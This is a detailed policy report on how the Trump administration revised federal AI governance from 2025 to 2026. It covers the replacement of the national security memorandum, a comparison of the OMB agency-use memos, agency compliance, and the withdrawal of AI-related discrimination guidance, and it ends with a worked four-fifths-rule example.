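Trump did not ask for a public list evaluating the federal documents made under the 2023 order. Eleven months later, he did ask for one covering state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of those laws that identified the "onerous" ones.

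Trump's later accounts of the review's results are general. In the December order, he wrote that his administration had updated "existing Federal regulatory frameworks" to remove barriers to AI across different sectors. In June 2026 he opened Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), by taking credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" Biden had placed on developers and researchers. Neither passage names a document the advisers had identified. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has headings for executive orders, fact sheets, remarks and articles, but none for the review.

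The advisers may still have found something or written a list, since they worked in the White House and could send their conclusions to the president or to agencies privately. But without published findings, the review is hard to judge. If an agency withdrew a guide in 2025, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the advisers had identified the guide, whether the agency acted on the separate instruction about DEI, or whether the agency's new leaders disliked it. If a document stayed in place, the advisers might have approved it or never looked at it.

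### The national security memorandum

National Security Memorandum 25, one of the most important documents to come out of the 2023 order, lasted until June 2026. The order had called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security, and Biden signed it in October 2024. It applied mainly to the government rather than to private companies. The full title is recorded in *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It refers to advancing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness".

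The revocation order did not cancel this memorandum, because the order's 78 items included no national security memoranda. Section 3(c) required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

In an executive order on 14 March 2025, Trump revoked two of Biden's national security memoranda, on the national security workforce and on arms transfers, but left the AI memorandum in place. The review under section 5 of Executive Order 14179 could arguably have covered the AI memorandum, because Biden had issued it in response to Executive Order 14110.

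Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after returning to office. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The law firm Crowell & Moring confirmed in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that NSM-25 was the memorandum Biden had signed in October 2024.

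The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explained the change by calling the Biden memorandum outdated and claiming that it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military too dependent on single suppliers. Neither the fact sheet nor the new memorandum identifies a provision of the old one that had these effects, so the criticism is difficult to check.

The new memorandum is more detailed than Executive Order 14179. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy advanced models from several suppliers. It also requires that their systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and forbids the agencies to use AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor speech or embed ideological bias. Companies must not be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far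 as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Many people saw the contract rule as a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

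Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, compared the two approaches in the same article. Under Biden, the government ran voluntary testing of advanced models through NIST, a civilian agency. Trump's memorandum moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance part of their contracts with suppliers. Nguyen described the result as "neither deregulation nor acceleration". This is fair, since the memorandum calls for faster adoption but also for standard testing methods, an AI test range and yearly reviews of agency policies.

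Nguyen was less satisfied with the ban on unlawful surveillance. The memorandum does not settle whether AI companies, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide what counts as unlawful. Nguyen wanted Congress to put the limits into a statute.

The change may also have left a gap in the rules. The new memorandum rescinded the old guidance at once but gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a new policy governing AI in national security systems. Agencies had to update their own policies only after the new policy came out. Until then, they could keep following the internal rules they had written under Biden, even though the presidential memorandum behind those rules had been rescinded.

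## New rules for the government's own use of AI

OMB replaced both of its AI memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline Trump set in Executive Order 14179. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22, on how they buy it, replaced M-24-18.

OMB could not cancel the old memoranda without replacing them, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act also required OMB to make AI contracts consistent with that guidance. Both laws cover independent regulatory agencies, so all four memoranda apply to those agencies. None of the four covers AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards described below.

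### The Biden-era memoranda

In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), singled out two classes of AI for special care. AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency used its output as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organization. The effect could be on their civil rights, their access to government services, or their chances of getting housing, credit or work. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or health, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable government assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, fell into both classes.

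Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI or stop using it. Young listed nine practices for both classes, including an impact assessment, realistic testing, a review by officials who had not helped develop the system, and training for its operators. She added six for rights-impacting AI, which dealt mostly with discrimination and an agency's duties to the people it made decisions about.

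M-24-18 applied these duties to contracts. The memorandum, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), is dated 24 September 2024, and the White House announced its release on 3 October (*OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government*, 2024). Contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI had to comply by 1 December. For other AI, the memorandum applied only to new solicitations and renewals from 180 days after it came out. By either date, the rules for other AI had been in effect for less than two weeks when OMB replaced them.

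### What OMB kept and what it dropped

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, merged the two classes into one, high-impact AI. Vought issued the purchasing rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the same day. The table compares the old and new instructions to agencies.

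| Subject | M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Chief AI officer | Appoint one, at federal pay grade 15 or above in smaller agencies | Keep or appoint one, at grade 14 or above in smaller agencies |
| Impact assessment | Cover purpose, data and risks; do not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Cover purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; have an official sign to accept the risk |
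| Testing before use | Show in realistic tests that the AI delivers its benefits and that the agency can control the risks | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not make without further human involvement | Provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Human review and appeal | Offer both where practicable | Offer both "when appropriate" |
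| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No such duty |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Offer a choice only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones, and stop if unlawful bias remains | Describe data on protected groups, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for violations of civil-rights law |
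| Public consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Let only the chief AI officer grant them; report them to OMB and publish a summary | The same |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| American products | No stated preference | Buy as much American-made AI as possible, within the law |
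| Vendor lock-in | Seek portable data and models, clear licenses and open pricing | Much the same |

The new high-impact category roughly combines the two old ones. The test is still whether an agency relies on AI output as a principal basis for a decision, and human approval of the output does not exempt the use. Both directors also listed uses that agencies must presume to be covered. Young listed 14 for each old category, and Vought listed 15 in all, many of them in nearly the same words. Vought's list leaves out voting infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, the monitoring of students, tenant screening and child custody. Some of these could still qualify under the general definition, which mentions education and housing, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do. The definition no longer mentions the environment.

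A smaller change in wording could matter more. Young presumed that the rules covered a listed use if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas Vought presumes this only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A program that suggests which visa files an officer should read first would probably have been covered by default under Young's wording, and someone would have had to justify exempting it. An agency can now more easily argue that the rules never applied to such a program.

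Lower-ranking officials can now remove an AI use from the category that requires extra safeguards. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" makes the decision and notifies the chief AI officer in writing, who can reverse the decision. Vought wanted trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risk. This is sensible in that the person running a program usually understands it better than an officer who oversees hundreds of tools, but that person may also have promised a superior that the tool would be ready by a certain date.

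Officials said they rewrote the rules to speed up AI adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The new rules add an exemption for pilots. An agency can test a high-impact use without the full set of practices if the trial is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Vought set no maximum scale or duration.

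Some of the changes add requirements for agencies. The official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use now has to sign for it, after seeing any concerns the independent reviewer raised. Young required an independent evaluation but no signature. Agencies also have to estimate what a system will cost and save, and should write a policy on their own use of generative AI.

### Buying AI

Under both purchasing memoranda, agencies are to avoid depending on a single supplier, test products on data the vendor has not seen, and stop vendors from using agencies' non-public data to train commercial models without consent.

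The dropped requirements mostly concerned harm. Young had wanted vendors to report serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours, to hand over the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination, and to help agencies notify people and handle appeals. For generative AI bought for use across an agency, she required terms on labeling realistic synthetic images, audio and video and on filtering harmful output, and she asked agencies to consider a system's energy use. None of this is in M-25-22. But many of the old terms had given agencies discretion. Agencies were to seek the discrimination test results "where appropriate" and the incident reports "to the greatest extent practicable", so a determined contracting officer could have done without either.

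Vought introduced a new but loosely worded preference for American products. He made it government policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, but he set no quota or price advantage. He also did not define an American product or say, for example, whether a foreign company's model qualifies after a domestic company adapts it. The purchasing rules took effect for new solicitations and renewals on 30 September 2025, 180 days after he issued them.

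In July 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14319, which also told agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. OMB followed with contracting instructions in its December 2025 memo, M-26-04. Those instructions concern bias in a model's answers, not whether an agency's software makes more mistakes about one group of claimants than another.

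### A fraud-detection tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a federal agency pays a monthly benefit and buys software that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The agency freezes payment on any claim that scores above 80 until the claimant proves it is genuine. Claims from one neighborhood tend to score high, partly because investigators opened more cases there in the past.

Under M-24-10 this tool was rights-impacting, because Young had listed fraud detection in government services and the agency froze payments based on the score. By 1 December 2024 the agency had to document where the software's data came from, test it on realistic claims, and give the results to reviewers outside the project. It had to check whether the tool performed worse for some racial or age groups, and whether a claimant's neighborhood was acting as a stand-in for race. If it could not adequately reduce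 the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for these decisions. It did not have to consult the people it was investigating, but it was supposed to consider consulting groups that could speak for claimants.

The agency had to notify a claimant whose payment it froze. Young gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that required notice. The agency could delay the notice if sending it immediately would harm an active investigation. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. The claimant could not opt out of the scoring, because agencies did not have to offer an opt-out for tools used solely against fraud.

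Under M-25-21 the same tool is high-impact, because the memo also lists the detection of fraud against government services. The agency had until 3 April 2026 to put the new practices in place. It still has to test the software, assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, arrange an independent review, train its staff and keep monitoring the results. It also has to work out the costs and get an official to sign. A claimant should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

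Under the new rules, an agency that uses AI to score claims no longer has to compare the tool's performance across racial or age groups. It must describe any information about protected groups in the data, but that description may be very short if the software never sees a claimant's race. The scores could still depend heavily on the claimant's neighborhood, which can correlate with race. A careful agency would check for this under its general duty to monitor for civil-rights violations, but others might not think to.

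The agency also has no duty under M-25-21 to tell the claimant that software flagged the claim. Other laws may require it to say that it has stopped the payment. A claimant who knows only that the payment has stopped might send another copy of a birth certificate, when it would have helped to challenge the software's score instead. If the agency first tried the tool in a single regional office, it could treat the trial as a pilot and follow the other practices only "where practicable".

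The contract with the vendor would also differ. Before, the agency would have asked the vendor for the results of any discrimination tests and for prompt warning of a serious malfunction. Now it must make sure the contract lets it carry out the practices in M-25-21 and test the tool regularly. It can still ask for the discrimination test results, but OMB does not tell it to.

### Continuity and loss

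Many observers thought OMB had kept most of the old structure. Brookings's *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that two executive orders from Trump's first term had already introduced risk-based principles and agency inventories of AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, as saying that the new version "retained a significant number of these risk management practices". He took this as a sign of bipartisan support for such safeguards.

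M-25-21 largely keeps the requirements of M-24-10. Each of its seven minimum practices has a counterpart in the earlier memo. It also keeps the chief AI officers, the governance boards of senior officials, the public compliance plans, the yearly inventories and the rule that an agency must stop using AI that fails to comply.

Most of the protections that Vought weakened or removed were among the six practices that Young had added for rights-impacting AI. He kept human review, but reduced consultation to an option to send feedback and made discrimination part of the general assessment and monitoring. He dropped individual notice and the opt-out, apart from the limited choice in pilots. The new memorandum would be familiar to officials who manage AI, but it gives people affected by a decision fewer protections than before.

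Notice was probably the most important of these, because people rarely contest a decision on grounds they know nothing about. In a March 2025 letter to OMB, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union asked it to keep the plain-language entries in agencies' inventories and the notice to people harmed by a decision (ACLU, 2025). OMB kept the inventories, which a statute requires in any case, but dropped the requirements for plain language and notice.

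The protections in M-24-10 were limited, however. Young attached phrases such as "where practicable" and "consistent with applicable law" to many of the duties. She also wrote that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so a claimant who never got a notice could not have sued under it. The practices had been compulsory for only four months when OMB rescinded them through M-25-21, or for no time at all where OMB had granted an extension, so people mostly lost protection that agencies had only begun to provide.

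The new deadline gave another year to agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline or met it badly. Until then, whether a high-impact system had any safeguards depended largely on what the agency had already done and what it chose to continue.

### What agencies did next

The larger agencies had to publish AI strategies, and all agencies had to publish compliance plans, within 180 days, by 30 September 2025. FedScoop reported that year that most agencies that published plans adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI and put their chief AI officers in charge of tracking it. Some agencies used more elaborate processes than others to identify such AI, and they differed in how closely they followed the required practices. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. mentioned pressure on its funding and staff that extended beyond its AI work. The National Archives planned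 to allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. That month, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had finished, several had not, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most high-impact uses among the agencies for which FedScoop gave a count. It listed 90 in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had filled in all nine compliance fields for them. It had retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment, where the requirements did not apply. This is roughly how the rule should work, although the fields record only what the department reported doing and don't show how well it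 tested the tools.

Other agencies' statements were more positive than their inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses and gave no information about an appeal process for the other two. The Labor Department said it had no active uses that broke the rules. It listed one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information.

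Some agencies reduced their compliance work by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for Microsoft's Copilot for office software and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system, and its one remaining high-impact use in operation still did not meet the requirements. These changes look defensible, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. But both agencies made them in the inventories they posted around the deadline, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they were correcting mistakes or avoiding the requirements. The General Services Administration's inventory did not classify its uses by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified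 no high-impact uses.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement apparently didn't apply to it. Anex-Ries thought waivers could become more common as agencies refined their approach, and that they would be a useful sign of how well the practices were working.

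The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor responded to FedScoop. They may have adopted the practices without reporting it, but several of them make decisions that can change a person's life. Anex-Ries found it "pretty concerning" that any agency was struggling to report progress two years after M-24-10.

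Homeland Security drew the most attention because of Mobile Fortify, an app its agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. OMB presumes biometric identification in law enforcement to be high-impact. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days by then, but Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because officials had known about the deadline for a year. If the app did not meet the minimum practices by 3 April, M-25-21 required the department to safely stop using it or obtain a waiver. When FedScoop published its account, the department was still using the app and had not posted the update that would have let the public check whether it had complied.

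## The guidance on discrimination and workers that was withdrawn

The OMB memoranda apply to software that agencies use. Between 2022 and 2024, several agencies also published guidance for private employers, landlords and lenders on how existing laws applied to AI. They withdrew much of it after Trump returned to office. Some of these documents were older than the 2023 order, so its revocation cannot fully explain why the agencies withdrew them.

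The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) formally rescinded documents by publishing notices that named them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and the Labor Department mostly removed pages from their websites. An employer who finds a dead link cannot tell whether the agency has changed its view of the law or only stopped publishing it.

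| Document | Date | Made under the 2023 order? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC document on disability and hiring software | 12 May 2022 | No | The EEOC took it off its website around 27 January 2025 |
| EEOC document on Title VII and hiring software | 18 May 2023 | No | The EEOC took it down at the same time |
| Labor Department bulletin on wages and hours | 29 April 2024 | Yes | Withdrawal not confirmed |
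| Labor Department guidance for federal contractors | 29 April 2024 | Yes | The department took it down by late February 2025 |
| Labor Department worker well-being principles and best practices | 16 May and 16 October 2024 | Yes | The department withdrew the best practices in the week of 20 January 2025 |
| HUD guidance on housing advertisements | 29 April 2024 | Yes | HUD formally withdrew it on 17 September 2025 |
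| HUD guidance on tenant screening | Announced 2 May 2024 | Yes | Formal withdrawal not confirmed |
| 67 CFPB documents on many subjects | 2011 onward | Not required by it | The CFPB formally withdrew them on 12 May 2025 |

### Hiring software

The EEOC published its first document on hiring software almost eighteen months before Biden signed the 2023 order. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022), the commission explained how the act applies when employers use software to assess applicants and staff. One of its main concerns was software that rejects people who could do the job. Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Employers Against Disability Discrimination* repeated the commission's example of a chatbot that rejects a wheelchair user for a cashier job because the applicant can't stand for hours, although a cashier can work sitting down. The Justice Department published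 a companion document that explained, for readers without legal or technical training, when an employer must adjust a test or a job for someone with a disability.

In May 2023 the commission issued guidance on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) covers disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. For example, a height requirement can exclude far more women than men even if the employer didn't intend it to.

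The commission advised employers to check whether their software had such effects. According to JD Supra's *Pre-Employment Testing Principles Apply*, it warned that an employer could be liable for a tool bought from a vendor. An employer developing its own tool might also have to compare the algorithms that worked and choose the least discriminatory one. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told TechTarget that the commission was only trying to help employers understand how existing doctrines applied to algorithms.

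Both documents disappeared after Commissioner Andrea Lucas became acting chair of the EEOC in January 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The commission also withdrew a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable technology at work, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

Lucas could remove both AI documents without a vote by the commissioners because the chair alone had approved them. The law firm Littler had pointed out in 2023 that approval by the chair alone is normal for what the EEOC calls technical assistance.

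Documents that the full commission had adopted were harder to remove. Trump dismissed Democratic commissioners, including Jocelyn Samuels, which left the EEOC without the quorum it needs to vote. A second Republican commissioner later restored the quorum, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* (Today's General Counsel). On 22 January 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment (James, Param and Blakely, 2026). It voted separately to rescind guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to an EEOC press release. The only public date for the removal of the AI documents is when reporters noticed that the pages were gone.

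The EEOC had not restored the pages by March 2026, when the National Law Review checked. A page titled "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" was still online, but its links to the 2022 document and to a tip sheet for workers no longer worked. Copies of the documents remain on the websites of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

### Workers and federal contractors

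The Labor Department wrote its AI guidance because the 2023 order required it. On 29 April 2024, two of its offices published documents within hours of a White House statement marking the order's first 180 days, according to Littler's *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order WHD and OFCCP Guidance Issued*.

The order had called for a reminder about paid hours. The Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the minimum wage and overtime laws, included it in a bulletin for employers that use AI to monitor or manage work. If a call center's software were to stop counting an employee's time whenever the keyboard was idle, and the employee spent twenty minutes a day reading printed instructions, the employer would still owe wages for those twenty minutes.

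The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices discrimination by companies with government contracts, wrote the second document. According to Shawe Rosenthal's *The OFCCP's AI Guidance for Federal Contractors (and Private Employers?)*, contractors were to keep meaningful human oversight, train the people who used AI, and make sure that vendors kept the records the office required. They were also to validate their selection methods by gathering evidence that a test predicts how well someone will do the job. The office suggested comparing the data used to create a tool with the contractor's own data, since a vendor's tool built from the résumés of software engineers, for example, may not assess electricians accurately.

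The department issued its broader advice on worker well-being as a set of principles on 16 May 2024 and added voluntary best practices on 16 October. The National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map* described the principles as a response to the 2023 order. Coren and Flanagan (2024), in *DOL Issues Updated Guidance on Employers' Use of AI in the Workplace*, listed human oversight throughout a system's development and use, notice to employees, and audits for unequal effects among the department's recommendations.

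The Labor Department withdrew the best practices in the week Trump took office, according to Law360. The law firm K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) reported at the end of January that the EEOC and the Labor Department had "pulled or updated" several AI publications. By 21 February, Cooley listed the contractor guidance among the documents that had been removed.

The contractor guidance would probably have been withdrawn even if Trump had kept the 2023 order. On 21 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14173, which revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order that the compliance office had used to enforce contractors' duties on race and sex. Without the 1965 order, the office had little reason to advise contractors on how AI affected those duties. Contractors' duties toward veterans and people with disabilities are set by statute, so Trump could not end them by executive order.

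### Housing

On 2 May 2024, HUD (2024) released two documents on the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination, and linked them to Biden's order. One, on tenant screening, was for landlords and the companies that score rental applicants for them. According to Planetizen's *HUD Issues Fair Housing Guidance for AI* (2024), HUD warned that landlords would be held responsible for discrimination by a third party's algorithm as well as by their own staff.

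The other document was about advertising on platforms that choose who sees each ad. An apartment owner can discriminate without turning anyone down if the platform shows the vacancy mostly to people of one race. HUD also warned against using targeted ads to steer people toward particular neighborhoods or to push predatory products on vulnerable groups. *HUD releases guidance on risk in using AI for advertising*, in National Mortgage News, quotes Demetria McCain, a senior HUD official, as saying that the Act applies to screening and advertising "including when artificial intelligence and algorithms" perform those tasks.

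HUD's fair-housing office withdrew the advertising guidance in a memo of 17 September 2025, almost eight months after the revocation. The memo also withdrew guidance on service animals, limited English proficiency and criminal records. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, the memo cited Executive Orders 14192 and 14219, which both concern deregulation in general. HUD applied a broad test to these documents, as summarized by the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC, 2026), under which each had to be required by statute, be consistent with the law, or reduce the burden of compliance.

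HUD published notice of this withdrawal in the Federal Register on 6 April 2026. It listed the advertising guidance by name and wrote that nobody inside or outside the department should rely on it. HUD promised new guidance "where necessary and appropriate". *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) reported that HUD announced the withdrawal of 13 more documents, mostly on fair housing, in July 2026. Navigate Housing, a housing organization, dated that second withdrawal to 25 September 2025.

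The status of the 2024 tenant-screening guidance is less clear. Summaries of HUD's notices mention documents on screening tenants by their criminal records, a narrower subject that HUD had covered separately. Those summaries do not establish that HUD formally withdrew its advice on screening software. The Act still applies to landlords whether or not it did.

### Credit and education

The CFPB supervises banks and other lenders. The 2023 order could not direct the bureau, whose withdrawals went far beyond AI. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau withdrew guidance issued since it began operating in 2011. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other documents. Many explained the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending, or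 the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the files that companies keep on consumers. Both laws matter when a computer program scores a borrower.

The bureau had started reviewing its guidance only a month earlier. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the bureau did not consider the withdrawals necessarily final and planned to decide later which documents to keep. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The NCLC advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court, since judges can still find their reasoning persuasive.

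The 2023 order also asked the Education Department for guidance on AI in schools, including a toolkit for education leaders. There is no known formal notice withdrawing that work.

### Why the agencies withdrew the documents

The Labor Department had written its best practices to satisfy the 2023 order and withdrew them within days of the order's end, so the revocation is a good explanation for that withdrawal. It does little to explain the withdrawal of the two EEOC documents, which were older than the order and so fell outside even the section 5 review.

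The EEOC's removals fit the new administration's campaign against diversity programs better than its orders on AI. Trump attacked those programs in the revocation order and signed Executive Order 14173, on diversity programs and contractors, the next day. Cullen (2025), in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website*, reported that the EEOC removed the AI pages along with resources for LGBTQ workers and a report on unequal opportunity. Cooley and K&L Gates linked the removals to the orders on AI. Officials may well have had both in mind, but a wish to promote AI would not explain why they removed pages on LGBTQ workers.

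Trump went further on 23 April 2025 by signing Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. The order came too late to explain the January removals, but it helps explain why the EEOC has not restored its 2023 document.

The order matters for AI because people harmed by software often have no other claim to bring. A rejected applicant can seldom show that anyone at the company wanted to exclude a racial group, and may not be able to identify any person who made the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* made this point about AI bias claims soon after Trump signed the order.

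To carry out the new policy, the EEOC planned to close all its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memo described in Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. People who had filed charges would get letters allowing them to sue on their own. Seyfarth reported that the EEOC had also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, the staff who would normally analyze a hiring program's results. The commission's enforcement plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029 prioritized intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*.

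In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they could make employers liable regardless of their likely intent and pushed them to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit liability to practices showing "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". That limit would nearly end disparate impact as a separate kind of claim, because such claims were meant to cover harm that nobody could prove was deliberate.

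That July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographic makeup of their workforces. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a plan to rescind its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. The law firm Ogletree reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027.

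### The four-fifths rule and an AI screen

Suppose a company gets 200 applications for warehouse jobs, 100 from each of two racial groups. An AI screening tool selects 60 applicants from the first group and 40 from the second for interviews.

The 2023 EEOC document explained how to check these results. Byte Back's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Assessing AI Employment Tools Under Title VII* (2023) set out the method. The employer calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied, which gives 60% and 40% here. It then divides the lower rate by the higher one:

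40% ÷ 60% = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally means that one group's rate is substantially lower than the other's. The warehouse screen's ratio is below 0.8, and 48 people from the second group would have had to pass for it to reach that level.

The rule comes from the 1978 guidelines, so it did not disappear with the EEOC's page. In 2023 the commission only confirmed that the guidelines apply to AI. If the planned rescission of the guidelines goes through, employers will lose those too.

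The EEOC also warned that the rule is only a rough guide. If the screen had passed 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would again be 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, a gap as wide as the one in the example would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. At a large employer, a screen that passes 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,000 of 10,000 from another has a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the rule, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The commission therefore told employers that meeting the rule did not guarantee that a tool was lawful.

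A low ratio does not prove a violation either. Courts have handled Title VII claims of this kind in stages, as Knappenberger described. The applicant has to show a significant disparity and connect it to a specific practice, here the AI screen. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to another method that would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

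Suppose the warehouse screen gives a high score to people who have driven a forklift and a low score to people with gaps in their work history. The company could probably defend the forklift criterion, since the job involves forklifts, but it would have more trouble defending the use of gaps. If it could ignore gaps, hire equally good workers, and pass 55 people from the first group and 50 from the second, the ratio would rise to 0.91, and the rejected applicants would have a strong argument. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it issued both AI documents, framed the legal question for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

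The Office of Legal Counsel would make this case much harder to win. It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job and would accept a practice that is merely rational or helpful. Applicants would need firm proof that the screen itself caused the disparity, and an alternative that worked equally well. The company might then successfully defend its scoring of work-history gaps by saying it expects people with steady records to stay longer.

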